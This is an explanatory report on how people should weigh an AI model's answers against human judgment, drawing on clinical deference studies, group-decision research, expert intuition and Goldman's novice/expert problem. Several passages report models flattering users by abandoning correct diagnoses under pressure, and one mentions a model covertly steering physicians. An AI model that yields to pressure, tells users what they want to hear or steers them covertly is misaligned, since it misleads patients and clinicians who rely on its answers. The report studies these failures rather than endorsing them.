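In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of reaction. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Some versions differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for the correct one if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

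| Model | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 19 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 20 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5 |

Here the two deference rates measure how often the model gave in to the clinician, so the last column is the model's discrimination. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 ended up agreeing with the clinician almost every time, but most of the 21 versions gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

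Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to talk out of a right answer, but it also made GPT-5 reject nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. Its ability to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones fell by about half. This may be because the cases GPT-5 still got wrong after reasoning were the hardest ones. But Lopez and colleagues tested only cases in which the model had already listed the correct diagnosis as a possibility, so the clinician was not proposing anything outlandish. Resistance to correction is therefore not limited to a 2023 model.

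### What a model's firmness is worth

Suppose a person objects and the model holds firm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is right:

chance that the model is right = *p*·*f* ÷ (*p*·*f* + (1 − *p*)·*g*)

Here *p* is the chance, before anyone objects, that the model is right, *f* is how often it keeps its answer when it is right, and *g* is how often it keeps its answer when it is wrong. If a model keeps its answer 80% of the time in both cases, *f* and *g* cancel out. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being right should still give it 50%, however impressive its defence.

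If the model instead holds firm 90% of the time when right and 40% when wrong, holding firm raises the chance that it is right from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. It gives way 10% of the time when right and 60% when wrong, so giving way is stronger evidence than holding firm and lowers the chance from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%.

The same calculation, again starting from 50%, shows how much each reaction in the table changes the chance that the model is right. If GPT-5 without reasoning holds firm, the chance rises to 80%, and if it gives way, the chance falls to 35%. With reasoning, a user learns very little when GPT-5 holds firm, since the chance rises only to about 56%, but giving way deserves attention because it lowers the chance to about 20%. When GPT-4o gives way, the chance barely changes, falling to 49%.

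In a real disagreement, the chance that the model is right before the person objects is rarely 50%. In the earlier example, an 80% accurate person and a 90% accurate model disagree on 26 yes-or-no questions in 100, and the model is right on 18 of them. Suppose the person objects every time, follows the model if it holds firm, and keeps their own answer if it gives way. If the model holds firm 90% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, as above, the person settles 21 of the 26 disagreements correctly (16.2 when the model holds firm and 4.8 when it gives way). Their accuracy across all 100 questions is then 93%, compared with 90% if they followed the model every time.

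With a 98% accurate model, the same rule lowers accuracy to 97%, a point below what the person would get by never objecting. The model is right in 19.6 of about 21 disagreements, so even when it backs down, its original answer was right 67% of the time. Someone who argues a very accurate model out of its answer has therefore probably made things worse, unless they have information the model lacks.

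### Rank, reasons and repetition

The rates also depend on who objects and how. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and two 2026 models, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5, on 308 medical exam questions with five options each.

In one experiment, each question came with a clinician's answer, and only the clinician's stated rank varied. When that answer differed from the one Claude Sonnet 5 gave on its own, the model switched to it 3.5% of the time if the clinician was described as a medical student and 14.4% of the time if described as a specialist. GPT-4o switched 2.0% and 12.8% of the time. Both models were slightly less accurate when given a medical student's correct answer than when given no answer.

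A claimed track record had a larger effect. Zhu and colleagues told the models that the physician had been right, and the model wrong, in all nine previous cases. Claude Sonnet 5 then gave up 69.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 32.2% without the record, and 11.1% of its right answers, compared with 1.6%. If the claim had been true, the model arguably should have deferred even more. But the model could not check the claim, which anyone could have typed.

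Whether the user gave reasons mattered most. The table shows how often GPT-4o changed its answer when a user said it was wrong and named another option, with or without an explanation. The explanations for correct answers came with the exam questions. GPT-4o itself had written the explanation for each wrong answer beforehand, on instructions to treat that answer as correct.

| Objection | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Chance the model is right if it holds firm, starting from 50% |
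|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 19.6% | 1.2% | 55% |
| With reasons | 93.5% | 31.2% | 91% |

Giving GPT-4o reasons made it abandon many more right answers, the result Zhu and colleagues stress, but it also made the model's reaction far more informative. If the model keeps its answer after a user has made the best case for theirs, the user has good reason to reconsider, whereas they learn almost nothing if they only said "you're wrong". The figures probably overstate how often people who are right would persuade the model, since few doctors argue as clearly as a prepared exam explanation.

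Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis can make one model more likely to give up a right answer and another less likely. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 without reasoning gave up 16.5% of its right answers when the clinician only asserted a wrong diagnosis, and 45.7% when the clinician also gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 73.9% after a bare assertion and 42.9% after reasons. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine explicit reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment.

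GPT-4o gave up 97% of its right answers to a reasoned argument in Lopez and colleagues' study, but 31% in Zhu and colleagues'. The first study used harder cases and argued for plausible wrong answers, whereas the second averaged over all four wrong options. These differences can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o still gave up 78.5% of its right answers when the clinician argued for a diagnosis that no expert would have listed. Anyone judging a model's firmness needs rates from their own kind of task, with objections like the ones they would raise.

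GPT-4o also gave in more often to groups than to a single physician. It abandoned 1.4% of its right answers when one physician named a wrong answer without giving reasons, 22% when three physicians agreed on the wrong answer, and 24.1% when the objection came from a hospital review committee. When the model was also told, in one sentence, that the current clinical guideline supported its original answer, all of these rates fell to 1.3% or less, although it did not look up the guideline.

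In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested whether models give more weight to human experts than to other models. They gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers that supposedly came from friends, experts or other AI models. These answers were right half the time. When nine sources all gave the wrong answer to a reading comprehension question, the models repeated it 36.5% of the time if the sources were experts and 16% if they were AI models. The models got about 11% of such questions wrong on their own, so some of these errors had nothing to do with how the sources were labeled.

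When a single expert and a single AI model contradicted each other, the four models rarely changed their original answers. Of the changes they did make, 81% to 95% were towards the expert, depending on the task. If the human was a friend instead of an expert, most changes were towards the AI model. The four models gave the expert label extra weight even when the expert was wrong.

Repeating an objection can change a model's answer even though it adds no information. Zhu and colleagues took 216 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and told it ten times in a row that they disagreed. It changed its answer at least once on 22.7% of the questions, with the first change coming on average between the fourth and fifth objection. Many of these changes didn't last, and after the tenth objection it was wrong on 13.4%. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release from September 2026, reports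 that some older models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation.

These swings favour a user determined to win. Someone who kept objecting and stopped as soon as GPT-4o changed its answer would have ended with a wrong answer on 22.7% of those questions rather than 13.4%. Claiming to be a senior physician did not help in this experiment, although rank had mattered when the model saw the clinician's answer together with the question. The experiment covered only answers that were initially right, so it can't show whether persistence would have corrected wrong answers more often.

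### People who don't argue

Many people may never argue back against a model. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which Tomaino and Jung asked participants to discuss matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. They told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both groups, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

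Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many explained that it has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded. People who expect their partner never to change position have little reason to think up counterarguments, and people who think up fewer are easier to convince.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* offers a competing explanation. Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them, and that they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Both explanations could be true. A study could separate them by telling some participants that their chatbot often changes its position. If Tomaino is right, those participants should argue more and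 yield less.

Either way, this effect would add to a model's skill at arguing. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not know whether their partner was human, so the AI's lead over champion debaters did not depend on this effect. A doctor who opens a diagnostic assistant knows it is an AI, but people have more reason to argue hard about a patient they have examined than about exercise times, and a professional may object more readily.

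GPT-4o gave up nearly every answer in the clinical cases when challenged, while GPT-5 with reasoning was harder to persuade. When a model reacts differently to right and wrong objections, people who assume it cannot be persuaded lose correct answers by not objecting. In the example with the 90% accurate model, a person who always follows the model gets three fewer answers right per 100 questions than they could by objecting.

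## Why does correct knowledge lose when its holder cannot explain it?

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up its wrong answers far more often when a user explained the right answer than when the user only stated it. People who are right but can't say why lack this advantage. Their knowledge is tacit, which means it shows in their judgments but they can't fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), observing that we know more than we can tell. Most people, for example, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to find it.

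*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter on nurses in intensive care units for newborns. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. By questioning the nurses about particular infants, the researchers identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

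A nurse who tried to justify her worry from textbooks would have found little to cite, and some of the signs she had noticed would have counted against her. A language model trained on the same textbooks would presumably have argued against her. But interviews about remembered cases don't show how often the nurses worried about healthy infants, so we can't tell how accurate their hunches were overall.

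### Asking for reasons can change the judgment

Two experiments in Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, suggest that giving reasons for a judgment can make it worse, so asking the nurse for hers may not help. In the first, described in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. After tasting, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university major. The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.11 for those who had given reasons.

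In the second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, which here meant student evaluations of the courses. Those who had to consider every feature of every course also agreed less with expert opinion, apparently because this made the courses seem more alike.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, propose that people who have to explain a feeling turn to whatever is easiest to put into words. Someone who likes a Monet may struggle to say why but easily say that haystacks are boring, and may then start to like the painting less. The researchers let 43 women choose a poster to take home. Of those who had not given reasons, 95% chose an art print over a humorous poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later,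 the women who had given reasons were less happy with their choice than the others when the researchers phoned them. Because this comparison uses the women's own satisfaction, it doesn't depend on whether experts are the right judges of somebody's taste.

The MIT Press Reader describes weaknesses in the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so their memories of the taste may have blurred. In an early version, five students who gave reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to be conclusive. The experiment is also weak support for the popular idea that people decide best when they don't think. One early study found that 60% of people chose the best of four fictional cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% after careful thought, but in a later experiment with almost 400 people,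 about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they decided.

Analysing their reasons may also harm experts less. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. But political knowledge mostly comes in words, so a well-informed person already has good reasons at hand, whereas a nurse who has learned to recognise sick infants by sight may not.

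Research on eyewitnesses comes closer to this kind of recognition. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Participants who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup than participants who had listed American states and their capitals, an effect the researchers called verbal overshadowing. Zwaan (2014), who took part in a later replication, reports in *Verbal overshadowing what can we learn* that 31 laboratories repeated the experiment. An error in the protocol put two tasks in the wrong order, so the laboratories ran a second version.

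In the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), participants who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4% less likely to pick him out than those who gave no description. When they described him 20 minutes later, after an unrelated task, they were 16% less likely. The later description relied on an older memory and also came closer to the lineup, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the larger drop. Some of the drop may also reflect caution, since a witness who has struggled to describe a face may hesitate to accuse anyone.

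A doctor who has to defend a visual impression just before a decision is roughly in the position of the second group, though nobody has shown that a specialist would lose as much. The interviewers who studied the nurses may have avoided the problem by asking what had happened with particular infants. Their interviews yielded enough to build a training programme for new nurses, but ward staff have no time for such interviews during a dispute.

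### What a group talks about

A person can also know a fact that would change the decision without the group ever considering it. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people who must choose between options A and B. Seven arguments favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, so the group should choose A if its members pool everything they know. But each person knows all four arguments for B and only three for A, one that everyone knows and two that the others don't. All three therefore prefer B before the discussion starts.

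Discussion could correct this, but Stasser and Titus expected it to be biased in two ways. An argument is more likely to come up if more people know it, and people tend to argue for the option they already prefer.

The first tendency alone can make B look as well supported as A. Suppose each of the three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any argument they know. An argument that all three know then has about a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while an argument that only one person knows has a 30% chance. On average, the group hears 2.6 arguments for B (4 × 0.66) and 2.5 for A (0.66 + 6 × 0.30), although there are seven arguments for A and only four for B. The second tendency makes this worse, because the people who know the unmentioned arguments for A currently want B.

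To test the model, Stasser and Titus had groups of four university students discuss three fictitious candidates for student body president and choose the best one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the members of these groups still had the complete profiles, but they chose the candidate who had the most supporters at the start, and their memories of the candidates were still distorted after the discussion.

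Many experiments have since found the same habit. Jarrett (2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, which spent most of their time on information that all their members already had. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups that were paid to choose well still picked the worse option most of the time. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

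People may still choose wrongly after all the relevant information is disclosed. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion containing all the information. Nobody could pressure them or cut the discussion short, yet they hardly ever found the best candidate. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt attribute this to people judging new information by whether it fits the preference they already have.

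A clinician and a model can often both read the patient's record, but only the clinician has seen the patient. The model can discuss only what is in the record or what the clinician types, so their conversation will probably focus on shared information even more than a conversation between colleagues would. A nurse who has only a bad feeling about a patient has no fact to contribute, unlike the nurse in Nevada, who could point to a dialysis catheter.

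### Answers that others can check

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when a group member who has the right answer can win over the rest. He distinguished problems with demonstrable solutions from matters of judgment, which have no accepted method of proof. In one example of the first kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of the students at universities such as MIT give this wrong answer, and up to 90% at less selective ones. But one person who knows the right answer can convince the others in a sentence by pointing out that a 10-cent ball would need a $1.10 bat, for a total of $1.20.

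Laughlin argued that such a demonstration requires the group to accept a common system, such as arithmetic, and to have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must also know enough to recognise the solution, and the member who is right needs the ability, the will and the time to show it to them. The nurse who senses an infection cannot show how she knows, and if her cues are not in any textbook, her colleagues have nothing to check them against.

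Even when a problem has a correct answer, a group member who is the only one to find it often fails to convince the others. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately on problems that required discovering a rule. The groups did about as well as the second-best of the four individuals at finding the correct rule, and as well as the best at rejecting implausible ones. This is likely because one person can refute a bad rule with an example that breaks it. A correct rule is harder to prove, since other rules may fit the same examples, so the person who proposes it probably needs an ally.

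However, people don't have to explain how they found an answer if others can check it. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone who hears "sky" accepts it, even if the person who thought of it doesn't know how they did. Someone who disagrees with a model may therefore do better to look for a test than for an argument. Blood tests could check the nurses' hunches, but they turned positive only later, so colleagues first had to decide whether to trust the nurses.

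### When "I just know" deserves weight

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. But they found that they both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation leads the expert to something stored in memory, which provides the answer.

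If intuition works like this, it can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

The neonatal nurse meets both conditions. Infections produce early signs, she sees many infants, and she soon learns from blood tests which of them were ill. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice and daily feedback from the market. But if public information could reliably predict that a share would rise, its price would already reflect this, so the trader can learn almost nothing from the feedback. Some traders will succeed by luck and become confident in a skill they don't have.

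Prompt feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

These conditions apply to particular judgments, so a job title alone doesn't show whether they are met. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both a 1992 list of professions with real expertise and a list of professions that perform poorly, because they do some of their tasks well and others badly. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. Even a skilled person can meet a case outside their experience, such as a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Klein emphasises that real experts often notice when a case is unusual,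 which is useful in a disagreement with a model.

How sure a person feels is much less useful. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about each new case. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from the consistency of the evidence rather than its quality. A charge nurse choosing between a colleague's hunch and a sepsis alert would therefore do better to ask what kind of cases the colleague has seen and how often she found out whether she was right.

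### The record of simple formulas

Decades of research give strong reason to doubt unexplained expert judgment. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, yet were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did equally well in 65.

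One reason is that people apply their knowledge inconsistently. Goldberg (1970), whose study Kahneman and Klein describe, had 29 clinicians judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he calculated the formula that best predicted that clinician's own judgments. On new patients, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained only the knowledge revealed by the clinician's judgments, so it must have been more accurate because it applied that knowledge the same way every time. The clinicians' inconsistency outweighed anything they saw in the scores that the formulas missed. But they judged only test scores, so they had no chance to notice a patient's manner or appearance.

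Kahneman and Klein attribute this record to the nature of the tasks rather than to incompetent experts. Most of the tasks offered only weak and uncertain cues, which statistical methods can find and use consistently but people cannot. The studies did not show clinicians missing strong cues that a formula had found. The formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the experts. A formula also needs a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that don't change, so an expert has a better case for overruling it when one of these is missing.

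Meehl himself allowed for strong evidence outside the formula. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction this week. The dialysis catheter in Nevada was this kind of evidence. But people can see such exceptions too often, and they may not use their extra information well.

*Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* compares a breast-screening AI with radiologists who, unlike the AI, knew the results of women's earlier biopsies. Among women without cancer, the AI wrongly flagged 3.6% of those with no biopsies and 8.5% of those with an earlier harmless finding. The radiologists' false alarm rate also rose, from 2.8% to 8.5%, although they should have been able to avoid such an increase because they knew the biopsy results. Since this comparison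 includes only women without cancer, it can't show whether knowing about the biopsies helped radiologists find tumours in others. Radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did make better diagnoses when they saw the patient's clinical history, so extra information can help.

### When the machine cannot explain itself

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of them flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman for further tests. The AI was in the same position as the nurse with a hunch, because it couldn't join the discussion to defend its view. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports what happened to the flags.

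| Who flagged the examination | Examinations discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The radiologists in the discussion recalled women about three times as often when a colleague had flagged them as when the AI had, although recalls on the AI's flag were over six times as likely to reveal cancer. This doesn't prove that they were wrong to dismiss the AI's other flags, because if they were stricter with the AI, they would have recalled only its most suspicious cases, and more of those would be cancer even if the two kinds of flag were equally good on average.

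Comparing cancers with all the flags discussed is more informative. The 1,886 flags raised only by the AI led to 19 detected cancers, and the 1,858 raised by only one radiologist led to nine. If the trial had recalled women flagged only by the AI at the same 14.2% rate as those flagged by only one radiologist, it would have recalled about 180 more women. If 3.4% of them had cancer, as among the women recalled on one radiologist's flag, the trial would have found about six more cancers. The true number could be higher or lower, because nobody yet knew how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers planned to examine this after a follow-up period.

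The AI's inability to explain itself may have contributed to the low recall rate, but its lone flags also had no human support, since two radiologists had already looked at each image and found nothing to flag. When one radiologist agreed with the AI, the recall rate rose from 4.6% to 38.6%, much as a correct answer in Laughlin's groups seemed to need an ally. The evidence in these cases was also stronger, since about 10% of the flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1% of the AI's lone flags. But stronger evidence can't explain why two radiologists who agreed with each other got more recalls than a radiologist who agreed with the AI, because the two radiologists' flags led to nine cancer diagnoses, while a nearly equal number of flags from the mixed pairs led to 61.

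Radiologists in a German screening programme were more receptive to an AI that prompted them to reconsider particular images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 260,739 examinations that radiologists read with AI support. They saw an alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The system raised alerts for only 1.5% of examinations, so the alerts probably concerned more suspicious images than many of the Swedish flags did. The difference in acceptance may therefore have little to do with how the AI presented them.

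The German radiologists also overruled the AI when it labelled examinations normal. They sent 8,032 of these examinations to a consensus discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. If they had accepted the AI's label every time, 1,885 women would have avoided a recall that found no cancer, but the programme would have missed 20 cancers.

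## How can someone choose between two experts whose arguments they cannot check?

The Swedish radiologists who discussed the AI's flags could look at the mammograms themselves, but a patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree usually can't check either side's reasoning. The same may be true of a manager choosing between an engineer and a model, or a juror hearing two opposing scientists. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks whether a novice in this position can have good reasons to trust one expert over the other. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople rely on experts blindly. Goldman disagrees and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts by others (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

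Goldman wrote about human experts. All five kinds of evidence work differently when one of the experts is a language model.

### Judging the argument or the arguer

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. In the Nevada case, anyone could have seen the catheter below the patient's collarbone, but knowing what the fluids would do to her took medical training.

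A novice who can assess an argument's premises and how well they support its conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification for believing that conclusion. An investor can do this with the index fund problem by repeating the calculation once they have seen it. Most expert arguments contain too many steps that only specialists can assess. The novice may then rely on indirect justification, which means inferring from how the experts argue which of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

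Goldman's example of arguing well is a dispute in which one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, but her opponent does not answer hers. A novice can notice this pattern without understanding the evidence, and the first expert's greater knowledge would explain it. Goldman considers quick and smooth replies a much weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

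The inference works only if experts argue this well more often when they are right. Suppose a human expert answers every objection in 60% of disputes when she is right and 20% when she is wrong. If the novice started at 50%, seeing her answer every objection raises the chance that she is right to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Now suppose a model answers every objection 95% of the time when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Seeing it do so raises the chance that it is right only to 51%. Seeing it fail would lower the chance to 33%, but the novice would seldom see that.

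A model can also raise more points than a human expert. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made dozens of checkable claims per conversation and replied almost instantly. A human expert can't rebut that many claims at that speed, so many will go unanswered even if they are wrong. To a novice, this looks like the superiority Goldman describes.

Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide to expertise where a convincing demeanour is lucrative, as it is for expert witnesses. Training on human approval creates a similar incentive, because it rewards a model for whatever raters find convincing. Checking the claims themselves is less vulnerable to this, though a model can still mislead by choosing which true facts to present. A novice facing a model should therefore put more effort into the few claims they can check and less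 into judging who is winning the argument.

### Why agreement among copies counts for little

Goldman shows that asking more advisers and going with the majority can fail. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has already heard from him learns nothing more by hearing from them.

His proof uses Bayes' rule. Once adviser X has given an answer, the value of hearing the same answer from adviser Y depends on this ratio:

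value of Y's agreement = chance that Y agrees when X is right ÷ chance that Y agrees when X is wrong

A follower who always agrees with X has a ratio of 1, so their agreement shouldn't change the novice's confidence in X. The same is true of someone who agrees with X 40% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement helps only if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right.

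The table applies this to a yes-or-no question on which the novice starts at 50% and every adviser is right 80% of the time.

| Advisers | Chance that the model's answer is right |
|---|---|
| One model | 80% |
| Ten exact copies of the model | 80% |
| Two models, the second repeating 80% of the first one's errors | 83% |
| Two models with independent errors | 94% |
| Ten exact copies against one person with independent errors | 50% |

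In the last row, the vote is ten to one but the evidence is evenly balanced. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so ten copies can look like ten advisers who reached the same conclusion independently. Disagreement between similar models deserves more attention than agreement. If the second model in the third row contradicts the first, the chance that the first is right falls from 80% to 50%, whereas agreement raises it by only 3 points.

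Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap, and a user would need to know how much they overlap on the kind of question at hand. Human experts also share teachers and textbooks. Goldman considers such influence widespread and says that a second expert's agreement can still count if that expert heard the first one's reasons and looked for flaws the first had missed. A second doctor who has read the chatbot's answer therefore adds something if she would have caught a mistake in it, but the trials of doctors who received wrong advice suggest that doctors often miss such mistakes.

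In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One exception is when people chose their guru carefully after comparing several, because their choice is evidence that he is reliable. This exception doesn't apply to copies of a model, because they didn't choose the model, but it does apply to a hospital that tested five systems and kept one.

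### Credentials, interests and track records

Academic degrees and professional licences tell a novice that other experts found someone competent. Language models can pass many of the same examinations, but a pass tells the novice less about a model's competence. A medical student who passes has also spent years examining patients under supervision, and people who do well in one part of medicine tend to be competent in others. Models' abilities are less even, so success on one task is weak evidence about another. In Baig and colleagues' test of research judgment, two of the best models at general agentic work did about as well as guessing.

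A novice can consider experts' interests without being able to check their arguments. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have mostly paid for studies of drugs they expected to do well. But a novice who knew nothing else would have reason to trust the nonprofit studies more.

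The company that trained a model, or the organisation that set it up, may have an interest in its advice. Users can rarely detect this from the conversation. Almost none of the neurocritical care physicians suspected that the model was systematically steering them. Disclosure doesn't solve the problem either, since the chatbot in the index fund experiment was just as influential when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human experts also have interests that distort their advice, such as avoiding a malpractice suit. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because agreement within the field then hides them. If developers all train their models on the approval of similar raters, the models could share a bias in the same way.

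Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Today only an astronomer can assess it, but on that day anyone there can see whether it was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning astronomy. The evidence is stronger when a question has many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely.

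This test suits models well. Researchers can run a model on thousands of old cases whose outcomes they know, while few doctors have a written record of their past judgments. But the comparison can be unfair to either side. Some of the old cases may have been in the model's training data. Case files also leave out what a nurse would have noticed at the bedside, so a test on paper can't measure how well she would have done there.

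Goldman argues that verified experts can pass their reliability on to the people they train, so a novice need not check every expert. It is riskier to assume that a new version of an AI model is as reliable as the previous one. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were not equally persuasive, and accuracy could also change between versions.

The most useful record would cover past disagreements between the same two parties. In the first example of this report, the model was 90% accurate overall but right in only 69% of its disagreements with the 80% accurate person. Such a record takes time to build. If a model was right in 14 of the last 20 disagreements, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If it was right in 70 of 100, the range would still be about 60% to 78%.

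Many novices will never get this information. Goldman points out that a juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that laypeople facing conflicting experts will reliably reach a better justified judgment than they started with. That seems right for a patient at home whose chatbot disagrees with a worried doctor on the phone. It seems less true of a hospital, which sees the same kinds of disagreement every week and usually learns how they turned out.

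### Splitting the difference or standing firm

Philosophers also disagree about what people should do once they know how reliable the other party is. They often start with epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. Christensen defends the conciliatory view, on which each friend should consider both answers about equally likely.

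Adam Elga supports this view by considering what would happen if one friend could favour her own answer every time they disagreed. She could count each disagreement as a mistake by the other, and would eventually conclude that she was better at arithmetic without ever having checked a bill.

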